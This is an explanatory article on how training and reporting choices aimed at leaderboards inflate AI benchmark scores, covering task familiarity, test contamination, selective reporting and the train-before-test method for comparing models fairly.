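# How Training and Testing Aimed at Leaderboards Changes AI Benchmark Scores, and How to Estimate the Effect on Underlying Capability

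## What a benchmark score contains besides capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. GSM8K is scored the same way but uses multi-step math word problems. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks, or by users' votes. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran until March 2025, gave every model the same questions in the same order, as *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) describes. On LMArena, people compare two models' answers, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

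Most models on these leaderboards are large language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has had little practice answering questions. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person rates the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the better-rated ones more likely. The developer chooses data at every stage, and any of those choices can change a benchmark score.

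Developers have good reason to want higher scores. Leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption, as Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, and chief executives cite their MMLU scores to shareholders, according to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) attributes the chipmaker Nvidia's $589 billion loss in market value on January 27, 2025 to benchmark claims. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, AIME 2024, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, though its reported training cost of under $6 million probably frightened investors at least as much. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, calls raising a score expensive but says the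 field has a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to build meaningful new benchmarks.

However, a motive to inflate scores does not establish that laboratories have inflated them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which leading laboratories publish results and once from the rest. The two estimates differed only slightly more than estimates from random halves of the benchmarks did, so the comparison gave no statistically significant evidence that laboratories optimize for benchmarks or report them selectively. The test was coarse, because a benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if even one laboratory had reported one result on it. Still, the result is a reason to demonstrate inflation in each case rather than assume it.

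### Five parts of a score

It helps to write a model's published score as a sum:

$$S = \lambda C + F + L + R + \varepsilon$$

Here $C$ is capability, the ability that the benchmark's designers meant to measure, which nobody observes directly. The loading $\lambda$ is how many points the score rises per unit of capability. $F$ is task familiarity, $L$ is the contribution of contamination (leaked test items), $R$ is what the developer gains by selecting which result to report, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Most benchmarks draw on several capabilities, so for them $\lambda C$ becomes a sum of such products. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses such loadings in a simulation where each developer has six capabilities, from reasoning to communication, and each benchmark weights them in proportions that the developers cannot see. With real models, researchers have to infer capabilities and loadings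 from how scores on many benchmarks vary together.

Task familiarity is the part of a score that comes from being used to the task's format and conventions. On MMLU, a model must know the answer and also handle a list of four lettered options, and small models often strongly favor option A whatever the question. "Cloze" scoring leaves out the list, and the model's answer is the option it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared the two methods in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They concluded that the usual form of MMLU tests both knowledge and multiple-choice skill, and that newer models score higher largely because of their multiple-choice skill.

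Task familiarity can raise benchmark scores considerably. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, with variants that other teams had fine-tuned from it. In the published results, the variants led the base model by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions, supplying the correct answer for only one example, and the gap almost disappeared. One variant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, kept a consistent lead. Wang and Heckel attribute most of the 27 points to familiarity and the remaining lead to reasoning ability. This assumes that the brief training brought out ability the base model already had and did not teach it new mathematics.

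Contamination is the presence of test items, or reworded copies of them, in the training data. *Soft contamination* distinguishes exact duplicates, which match a test item word for word, from semantic duplicates, which have the same content in different words. For example, one item in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training data of the open model Olmo 3 contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. A filter that searches for matching strings will miss it. Training on such copies tends to produce what the paper calls shallow generalization: scores rise on the copied items and on other items from the same benchmark, but usually not on related benchmarks. This falls somewhere between memorizing and learning the subject, and it makes $L$ and $F$ harder to separate.

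Noise comes from which questions happen to be on the test and from randomness in the model's answers. The first kind is easy to estimate. For a model that gets half its answers right, the standard error of the score is about 9 points on a test of 30 questions (the length of one year's AIME), 2.2 points on 500 questions and 0.4 points on MMLU. A small gap between two models therefore often doesn't show which is better. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Two of the top systems scored 79.2% and 78.8%, a difference of two tasks. Of the 45 pairs among the top ten, 39 could not be ranked under a rule that required a gap of at least two points and a 95% interval that excluded zero.

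A benchmark score includes random error, which averages out to zero across repeated measurements. If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the highest score, the error in that score tends to be positive.

Suppose two models, A and B, both have a capability of 60 on some scale, and the benchmark's loading is 0.8, so capability gives each of them 48 points. B's developer put thousands of multiple-choice questions into the training data, while A's developer put in only a few. About 4% of the test items also leaked into B's training data. B would otherwise have missed roughly half of them, so the leak added about 2 points to its score. B's developer also tested ten near-identical variants, whose scores had a standard deviation of one point, and published the best. The highest of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so this choice added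 about 1.5 points.

| Part of the score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability × loading (60 × 0.8) | 48 | 48 |
| Task familiarity | 3 | 8 |
| Contamination | 0 | 2 |
| Selection of the reported result | 0 | 1.5 |
| Noise | −1 | 0.5 |
| Published score | 50 | 60 |

A reader who sees only the leaderboard scores of 50 and 60 mistakenly concludes that B is much more capable. The reader can't detect the mistake from the scores alone, because each is the sum of five unknown terms. Separating the terms requires training both models equally on the task, writing new questions, or obtaining the scores that B's developer left out.

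The sum is a simplification. It assumes that the benchmark relates to capability in the same way for both models, which statisticians call measurement invariance, and it ignores interactions between the parts. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) tested the same abilities with more and less demanding forms of question and found that the demanding forms lowered scores most for models with fewer parameters or less training. An unfamiliar format thus lowers a weak model's score more than a strong model's, so $F$ depends partly on $C$.

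### From a shared training set to freely chosen data

For decades, benchmark designers kept familiarity and contamination roughly equal across competitors by having everyone train on the same data. TIMIT, a speech dataset whose first prototype was released in December 1988, had the split into training and test data that later became standard. *Fairness and machine learning* (2021) links the rise of such benchmarks to Charles Wayne, a program manager at the US defense research agency DARPA, and observes that they made "hill climbing" possible, which means changing a system a little, testing it, and keeping whatever raises the score. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon running one every hour.

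Under that arrangement, according to *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024), the designer of an evaluation generally specified both the training set and the test set. All the competing systems learned from the same examples in the same format, so $F$ was about the same for everyone and $L$ was close to zero. A difference in scores therefore reflected the learning method, plus selection and luck. Selection could have a large effect, since the test sets were public and researchers used them repeatedly. The rankings nonetheless held up well. Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that popular image-recognition models rank in much the same order on the tiny CIFAR-10 dataset as on the far larger ImageNet. When researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately dissimilar dataset of noisy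 web images, they ranked in the same order. Accuracies, however, did not carry over from one dataset to another, even between similar ones.

Because predicting the next word needs no human labels, each company could train its language models on whatever text it managed to collect. Outsiders now seldom know what a model was trained on before it was tested. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* reviewed the documentation of 30 language models. For 23 of them, developers had published results on public test sets without adequately reporting how much those sets overlapped with the training data. Hardt compares the situation to an exam in which a worse student may have scored higher simply by cramming better.

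Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues collected examples from technical reports of how developers have used the new freedom. The makers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 included instruction data, meaning example requests with suitable responses, in pretraining. The makers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. Google and Meta chose the proportions of the pretraining data for Gemma and Llama 3 by trying alternatives and checking benchmark results. This last method lets benchmarks shape the model without any test-like training data.

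### Which interventions act on which part

A leaderboard intervention is any choice a developer makes in training, testing or reporting to raise a model's leaderboard position. The main kinds differ in which term of the sum they change and in how the field regards them.

| Intervention | Part it acts on | Standing | Can it build real skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on benchmark-adjacent data | Familiarity, often capability too | Accepted as practice, disputed as a basis for comparison | Yes |
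| Training on leaked or reworded test items | Contamination | Condemned if deliberate | Seldom beyond the benchmark |
| Choosing the variant or test setup | Selection; a new setup can also change what the score measures | Accepted if disclosed, otherwise disputed | Only if the choice also works better in use |
| Publishing only the best of many scores | Selection | Condemned if hidden | No |

Benchmark-adjacent data resembles a benchmark's tasks in format, subject or style but doesn't contain its test items. Using it is one form of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the evaluation task during training, but not the test items themselves. They say this "is not a malpractice" and compare it to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and the organizers did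 not ban the practice afterwards, so athletes everywhere took it up. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) was stricter. It counted a model as contaminated if its training had included data of the same kind as the test, even when the developer had done this openly and on purpose. The reason was that results from a model already trained on a task cannot support claims about its "few-shot" ability, the ability to pick up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. The two positions are compatible, because a reader may be wrong to compare the resulting score with that of a model that had no such training, even if the developer was right to train on the data.

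*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) provides the best evidence that benchmark-adjacent data builds skill. It reports experiments with over 500 models, some of them pretrained on documents selected for their similarity to benchmark training examples. Models trained on the selected data performed as well as models trained with 2.1 times as much compute on DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing dataset, and results improved on nine of ten tasks. When the experimenters selected documents to match one set of benchmarks and tested on a different set, the models still equaled or beat the baselines. Familiarity with one particular test cannot explain that result, but different benchmarks often share a format, and familiarity with the format may explain some of the gain.

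Researchers do agree that test data should never appear in the training set. When it does, it is hard to tell who is at fault, because reworded copies also arise innocently, when two people independently write the same exercise. *Soft contamination* reports that reworded copies are widespread despite what it considers good-faith efforts by laboratories to remove exact copies. In one of its experiments, training on reworded programming problems also raised scores on a second programming benchmark, so training on leaked items may produce some real learning.

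Choosing the variant that scores best is ordinary engineering when the developer releases that variant, and users benefit if it really is better. The test setup is harder to judge. Huang points out that, for a system that uses tools or works through many steps, a score applies to a whole configuration: the model, its prompts and control logic, its tools, its budget and the method of grading. On tau2-bench, a benchmark for such systems, the same models scored 17.7 to 20.4 points higher when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded than when only a single attempt counted. The two scoring methods measure different quantities, so their results are not directly comparable.

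*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes developers who submit many models under different names and report only the top performer, and classes this as benchmark hacking. Few people defend the practice. To discourage it, the Open LLM Leaderboard made every submitted model's results public and permanent, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). By the time it closed, the leaderboard held results for 4,576 models on six benchmarks.

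### Inflated relative to what

Inflation is the part of a score gain that does not reflect a gain in the capability the benchmark's designers meant to measure. Applying this definition requires specifying that capability, but people use the same score for different purposes.

A company that will use a model without modifying it, on tasks in the benchmark's format, wants to know how well the model performs as released, so B's extra familiarity with that format is a real advantage. For this company, five of the ten points between A and B are genuine, 3.5 are inflation from contamination and selection, and 1.5 are luck.

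A second company plans to fine-tune whichever model it buys on its own data, so it needs to know each model's potential after adaptation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reserves direct evaluation, which tests a model as it comes, for questions about deployment. For questions about potential, it trains every model on the task before testing. Since A will learn the format during fine-tuning, B's five points of familiarity also count as inflation for this company, and the real difference between the models is zero.

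For people who want to know how fast AI is advancing, the target is usually a third one, ability on tasks unlike any in the training data. Whether the five points count as this ability depends on how far the habits behind them carry over to other kinds of task, which can't be determined from the benchmark score alone.

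## Fine-tuning on data that resembles the benchmark

In the invented example, five of Model B's ten extra points came from the thousands of multiple-choice questions in its training data. Real developers add similar data at every stage of training, and many describe it in their technical reports. A few have measured how many points it adds.

### How the data enters training

Pretraining often ends with a phase in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network, falls toward zero. Developers save much of their best data for this phase, and some mix in instruction data, which *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes as a warm-up for downstream tasks. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding instruction data at the Chinese video company Bilibili. They finished training a partly trained model with 1.9 billion parameters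 twice, for 50,000 steps each time. The only difference was that one run used just natural text, while the other included 7% instruction data.

| Benchmark | Natural text only | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K | 12.8 | 28.9 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 12.2 | 18.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 63.2 | 57.8 |

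Li and colleagues say the effect is large enough to reorder public leaderboards. They released two full models, one trained with instruction data and one without, so that others can account for the effect. The drop in HellaSwag score suggests that the instruction data did not make the model better at everything.

NVIDIA also put synthetic "MMLU-style" questions and answers into the later stages of pretraining, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). The company publishes datasets of this kind, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports using one to train another organization's model. A developer can therefore give a model some familiarity with MMLU by training it on a downloaded dataset, without aiming at the benchmark.

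Developers can also choose their data mixture by its benchmark results, as Google and Meta did. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the Olmo 3 model, describes one way to do this. The developers trained many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different proportions of web pages, scientific papers, code and other sources, and tested them on a suite of benchmarks. For each task, they fitted a regression to predict performance from the proportions. Then they chose the mixture with the best predicted average. The chosen mixture of web text leaned heavily toward science, mathematics and software. When the developers swapped in benchmarks that emphasized question answering, mathematics or coding, the resulting mixture favored that ability. To guard against overfitting, they kept four benchmarks out of development and did not run them on Olmo 3 before its release. NVIDIA's report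 *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) says that the last fifth of pretraining focused on "high-quality data and benchmark accuracy".

Many benchmarks come with a training split, which contains questions that the designers released for training and do not use for scoring. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports fine-tuning research models on 122,000 examples from such splits, including those of ARC and the reading test RACE. Accuracy on held-out questions of the same kinds rose from 23% to 66%. Since guessing among four options gives 25%, the models had apparently been unable to use the format at all before fine-tuning. Models can also be trained on these splits indirectly, through instruction data. Flan, a popular collection of such data, consists of benchmark data reformatted with templates, and the *Olmo 3* developers had to remove more than 60,000 training examples of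 one reading benchmark, DROP, from sources such as Flan.

Training splits are small, so developers use other language models to generate more questions from them. Olmo 3's developers generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. For *Nemotron 3 Super*, NVIDIA generated about 3.5 million questions from MMLU's auxiliary training set, which consists of questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks. For HumanEval, which has no training split, NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from the test itself and had models write new problems that combine them, about 15 million of which remained after cleaning. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the approach to many benchmarks, using only their training splits as seeds. In a trial run, the new questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8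 to 41.9, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten options per question, from 64.8 to 66.6.

For agents (models that use tools over many steps), the adjacent data is a set of practice tasks. Reinforcement learning for *Nemotron 3 Super* covered 21 environments and included a separate stage for software engineering, and NVIDIA tested the result on SWE-bench and other benchmarks. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks and a check for overlap with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. The check looked for copied passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. It can find contamination but can't rule out task familiarity, because practice tasks have to resemble the test tasks to be of much use.

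### What a model learns from it

A language model can know a fact and still fail a multiple-choice question about it. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model became competent at different kinds of factual question during pretraining. The model could complete a factual sentence after 70,000 training steps, answer an open question after 85,000, answer a multiple-choice question after 99,000, and answer a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000.

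Developers of small models often run into this problem. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), a report on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, notes that scores on the cloze version of a benchmark level off much earlier in training than scores on the lettered version. The model's developers concluded that the main difficulty was the format, so they generated multiple-choice questions from documents the model had already seen in pretraining. These questions could teach the format while adding few new facts. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that answered in paragraphs when the prompt asked for one letter. The paragraphs contained the right answer, but a program that looks for a letter would mark them wrong. The remedy was a set of exercises that require no knowledge, such as giving the label of the sentence "He feels good without Rupert" from a list of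 four labeled sentences.

Small details of format can affect a benchmark score more than ability does. The *Olmo 3* developers tried training on conversations with special markers at the start and end of each turn. The model began to print the markers in its answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. The developers also found that all of GSM8K had leaked into some of their data, yet the leak did not raise the score. They pass on an explanation from the team behind another open model, that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

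Data that teaches a format should help most on tests in that format. *Olmo 3* describes Reddit-to-Flashcards, a dataset of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from academic discussions on Reddit. Compared with training on web pages alone, it raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8. Scores on questions with free-form answers fell from 53.4 to 52.5, and GSM8K fell from 22.4 to 21.2. If the questions had mainly taught facts, the free-form scores would probably have risen too, although some of those tests measure reading comprehension more than knowledge.

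The synthetic MATH problems had a broader effect. A short training run on an even mix of these problems and web text raised the model's MATH score by 13.2 points and its GSM8K score by 13.9. Both gains are measured from the model before the run, so they include any contribution from the web text. GSM8K's word problems are much easier than MATH's problems and are worded differently, so familiarity with MATH alone is unlikely to explain a gain of that size, and the model had probably become better at mathematics.

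### Fifty-six models, before and after the same training

Experiments like these require access to a model's training data, which outsiders rarely have. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a way to estimate the effect without it. They studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained by various developers between 2021 and mid-2024. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after, because technical reports from late 2023 onward begin to mention practices such as including instruction data in pretraining.

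Newer models often had more computing power behind them, so a simple comparison of averages would be misleading. The study therefore fitted this regression to the scores on each benchmark:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is the model's accuracy. $C$ is pretraining compute here, although it meant capability in the earlier sum. The study estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (pieces of words). $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and essentially zero on GSM8K. The threshold $c$ is the level of log compute at which models start to do better than guessing, and the "max" keeps the compute term at zero below it. Above the threshold, $\alpha$ is the gain in accuracy per unit of log compute. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the average advantage of newer models at equal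 compute. The full equation also has a noise term.

The estimate of $\theta$ was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Both were statistically significant, using standard errors that account for similarities among models from the same family. The regression explained more than 90% of the variation in scores.

The researchers then gave all 56 models the same additional training. For MMLU, they used the roughly 100,000 questions in its auxiliary training set, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 examples from two collections of worked math problems. Many older models that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit gains, while newer models improved comparatively little. Afterward, $\theta$ was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark (about −0.5 points on MMLU). The same pattern appeared when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024,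 and in a separate set of 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

If task training explains the gap, adding it to older models should recreate the gap. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a copy of each older model above a minimum size on the task data. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than newer models had beaten older ones. The small excess makes sense, since every copy had the task training but perhaps not every newer model did. When the researchers then trained the originals and the copies on the same data, the gap disappeared again.

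Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues next changed the test format and kept the models the same. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, and newer models had no significant advantage on either. When both were rewritten as lettered multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU, newer models gained a large advantage, about as large as the one on MMLU, although the underlying questions were the same. When MMLU was scored by the cloze method instead, the newer models' advantage shrank and was no longer significant. Skill at multiple choice explains this pattern well, while memorization of test items explains it poorly, because a model that had memorized the answers to MMLU should have kept at least some of its advantage under cloze scoring.

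Fine-tuning on MMLU's auxiliary set also closed the new gaps on the rewritten ARC and HellaSwag. The researchers conclude that the adjustment data needs to resemble the task but not the particular test. The HellaSwag result is better evidence for this than the ARC result. The auxiliary set includes questions from ARC, as *Nemotron 3 Super* notes, but most of its questions are unlike HellaSwag's task of picking a continuation.

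The method worked less well on harder benchmarks. In June 2024, Hugging Face replaced the tests on its Open LLM Leaderboard, partly because it suspected that some models had trained on benchmark data or closely related data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried five of the replacements, and newer models still had a statistically significant advantage at equal compute on all five. The same fine-tuning as before, not adapted to the new tests, removed the gap on GPQA and on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. A leak was already an unlikely explanation for the GPQA gap, because the benchmark's designers restrict access to its questions. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the gap fell by 40% to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. But it fell by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest MATH problems, and remained significant on both.

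One possible reason is that most of the training questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the gap after training fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant. These results also can't rule out that a gap remaining after equal training reflects real progress on difficult material.

### Rankings, progress and emergence

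Giving every model the same fine-tuning changed their ranking as well as their scores. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, they moved by an average of 4.8 places and a maximum of 16. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5, whose developers had put instruction data into pretraining, looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three model families followed nearly the same curve of accuracy against compute.

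The adjustment also shrank the apparent progress of the field. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of compute, once for the older models and once for all models, and measured the area between the two curves. After equal training, that area was about a sixth of its original size. This measure omits savings in running costs, and newer models tend to be cheaper to run because they are small models trained on a great deal of text. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, closely matched the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with similar pretraining compute. The regression shows no improvement in this case, even though the smaller model costs less per answer.

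Fine-tuning on task examples can also lower the scale at which "emergent" abilities appear. Researchers call an ability emergent when models perform at the level of guessing up to some scale and then improve sharply, so that the scores of small models don't predict those of large ones. On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of pretraining, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, the threshold dropped to about $6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. A straight line also fit the relationship between log compute and accuracy better, with $R^2$ rising from 0.63 to 0.95. The results on GSM8K were similar.

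A well-known alternative explanation of emergence is that it results from the scoring rule. Accuracy doesn't capture gradual increases in a model's confidence in the right answer, so a smooth improvement can look like a jump. The usual remedy is a score such as the Brier score, which measures how far the model's stated probabilities are from the truth. In this study, the jump on MMLU remained with the Brier score, whereas cloze scoring produced a smoother curve. Small models seem to have known more than MMLU showed, and much of the "emergence" seems to have been models learning to handle lettered options. Fine-tuning small models before testing them, or using cloze scoring where the benchmark allows it, should therefore give better forecasts of a large model's abilities.

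### The causal argument and its assumptions

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues set out what has to be true for task training to be the cause of the newer models' advantage. They let $T$ stand for the amount of training on the test task, which nobody can observe. A model's date affects its compute and its task training, compute may also affect task training, and all three affect accuracy. Leaving out noise, accuracy is

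$$A = f(C) + \psi N + \gamma T + \eta$$

where $f$ is a curve fitted to log compute, $\psi$ is the direct effect of being newer, $\gamma$ is the effect of task training, and $\eta$ is a constant. Fine-tuning every model on the same data is treated as an intervention that sets $T$ to one value, $t$, for all of them. Accuracy then becomes

$$A_t = f(C) + \psi N + \gamma t + \eta$$

Since $\gamma t$ is now the same for every model, any remaining difference between newer and older models at equal compute is the direct effect $\psi$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $A - A_t = \gamma(T - t)$. The difference in this quantity between newer and older models at equal compute is the indirect effect, the part of the advantage that comes from task training.

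The indirect effect was 7.1 points on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The direct effect was −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The MMLU estimate suggests that any direct effect is small. The GSM8K estimate is much less precise and is consistent with a real advantage of up to about six points.

The argument assumes that fine-tuning brings every model to the same $T$. Some models had already seen far more task data than others, so this can hold only if task training saturates, meaning that further examples stop helping. The study's evidence for saturation is that older models caught up with newer ones, but the argument is supposed to explain that same result. *Nemotron 3 Super* provides some independent support. NVIDIA took a late checkpoint of an earlier model and continued training it on 100 billion tokens, of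 which 1 billion came from the questions derived from MMLU's auxiliary set. The MMLU score rose only from 77.2 to 77.5. However, the 11-point gain on GPQA in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* shows that saturation on one benchmark doesn't imply saturation on another.

Another assumption is that fine-tuning after pretraining has roughly the same effect as including task data in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by training a classifier to tell newer models from older ones using only their compute and benchmark score. It was right 65% of the time with MMLU scores and 74% with GSM8K scores. When the older models had been fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, accuracy fell to about 52%, close to chance. This is a weak test because there were so few models and the classifier had only two numbers for each.

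The Bilibili experiment is stronger evidence, because Li and colleagues varied the pretraining data. Adding instruction data raised scores by 7.5 points on MMLU and 16.1 on GSM8K, close to the gaps of 7.3 and 19.1 between newer and older models. The match is partly luck, since a different share of instruction data would presumably have given different numbers, and the result comes from a single small model. Still, the experiment shows that a modest amount of instruction data in pretraining can produce a gap of about the size observed. For reasoning data, *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) describes a fuller design, in which base models with different pretraining data all receive the same later fine-tuning, so that the effects of early and late exposure can be separated.

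Several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, got worse under the standard fine-tuning settings, so the researchers had to lower the learning rate for them. To check whether the fine-tuning recipe favored older models, they let each newer model use the best of five learning rates while the older ones kept their original settings. The gap on MMLU moved from −0.5 points to +0.5, which is still negligible.

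The hardest assumption to defend is that fine-tuning changes only the model's preparation for the test. Training on six hundred thousand worked math problems may also teach mathematics. If it does, older models gain a real ability that newer ones already had, and the equations count that ability as task training. On MMLU, newer models had no significant advantage in the cloze format, which removes the lettered options, so they probably didn't know more at equal compute. GSM8K has no comparable check. The study establishes that task training accounts for most of the gap on both benchmarks, but it shows only for MMLU that the gap was largely due to format.

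### Whether the practice is legitimate

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the practice legitimate and impossible to prevent. They use the comparison with altitude training mainly to argue that a ban would fail, because competitors will use what they know about the conditions of a contest and evaluators cannot reliably detect what a model has trained on. They think the fair response is to give every model the same preparation, an idea that later studies have tested on many more benchmarks.

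Developers defend this kind of training. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* says that NVIDIA's synthetic questions "preserve the underlying capability being tested" and do not reproduce test items. On this view, a benchmark samples a skill worth learning, and the purpose of training is to teach such skills. This is a good argument against any reading of the 56-model study that treats the newer models' gains as illusory. A model that used to solve few word problems and now solves many has gained a useful ability. Even practice at multiple choice has some value, since a model that replies with a paragraph when asked for a letter is failing to follow instructions.

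The objection is stronger for some benchmarks than for others. People want models that can do mathematics or fix software, so training on similar tasks develops skills they will use. Few people need a model to choose among four lettered options, a format MMLU's designers used because it is easy to score. The same kind of training can therefore produce real progress on GSM8K but mostly inflate scores on MMLU. GPQA is harder to classify. NVIDIA's model started at 30.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so its 11-point gain could come from improvement in science, test technique or both.

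Fine-tuning all 56 models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, very little compared with the compute used to pretrain them. Even if the resulting skill is real, any competitor can add it with little compute, so a lead that comes from it is poor evidence of a better base model. For the same reason, the *Olmo 3* developers use question-and-answer data but keep it out of the main stage of pretraining, partly because its "outsized impact on evaluation results" could confuse their comparisons of other data sources.

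The choice of target benchmarks also affects how much general ability improves along with the scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that models pretrained on documents resembling the ten evaluation benchmarks scored highest on those ten but lost some broader capabilities. The researchers suggest that targeting a diverse set of benchmarks, 39 in their case, builds more widely useful skills.

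## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned 56 models on the same data to find out why newer models outscored older ones. An evaluator can do the same to compare any models on any benchmark with suitable training data. Zhang and colleagues developed this approach into a general method, train-before-test, and tried it on many more benchmarks.

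### The procedure

The evaluator first chooses the preparation data, usually the benchmark's own training split. Zhang and colleagues required at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark and used at most 50,000. They set aside a validation set, a batch of questions for comparing versions of a model before the test. They then trained each model for five passes through the examples at each of three learning rates. For each model, they kept the checkpoint (saved version) that did best on the validation set and ran it on the test questions.

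Every model therefore gets the same data and the same settings to choose from, but the learning rate can differ between models. This matters because the standard settings in the 56-model study made a few newer models worse. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues froze each model's original weights and trained only small matrices added to them, a technique called LoRA.

In the earlier sum, preparation changes $F$, task familiarity. If it makes the invented Models A and B equally familiar with the task, B loses its five-point advantage from familiarity. B keeps the two points it gained from leaked test items, because practice on other questions doesn't erase memorized answers. Random error also remains. The gain from selection shrinks but doesn't disappear. B's developer can't pick a favorable test setup, because the evaluator runs every test, but the developer can still enter the best-scoring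 of ten variants.

Some models learn more than others from the same examples, so a model's score after preparation also depends partly on how well it adapts. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) acknowledge in *Leaderboard Incentives* that the method may make it harder to distinguish this ability from a model's underlying ability to generalize.

### Sixty-one models on 24 benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 open models from six families on 24 benchmarks, which covered language understanding, common sense, general question answering, science, mathematics and medicine. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 models in total. They then measured how similar the model rankings were across benchmarks.

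Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$. To calculate it for two benchmarks, one takes every possible pair of models and checks whether both benchmarks put the pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A $\tau$ of 1 means that two rankings are identical, 0 means that they agree on as many pairs of models as they disagree on, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The average $\tau$ between benchmarks was 0.52 under direct evaluation and 0.76 after preparation. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average ordered 24% of the 1,830 pairs among the 61 models differently before preparation and 12% after it.

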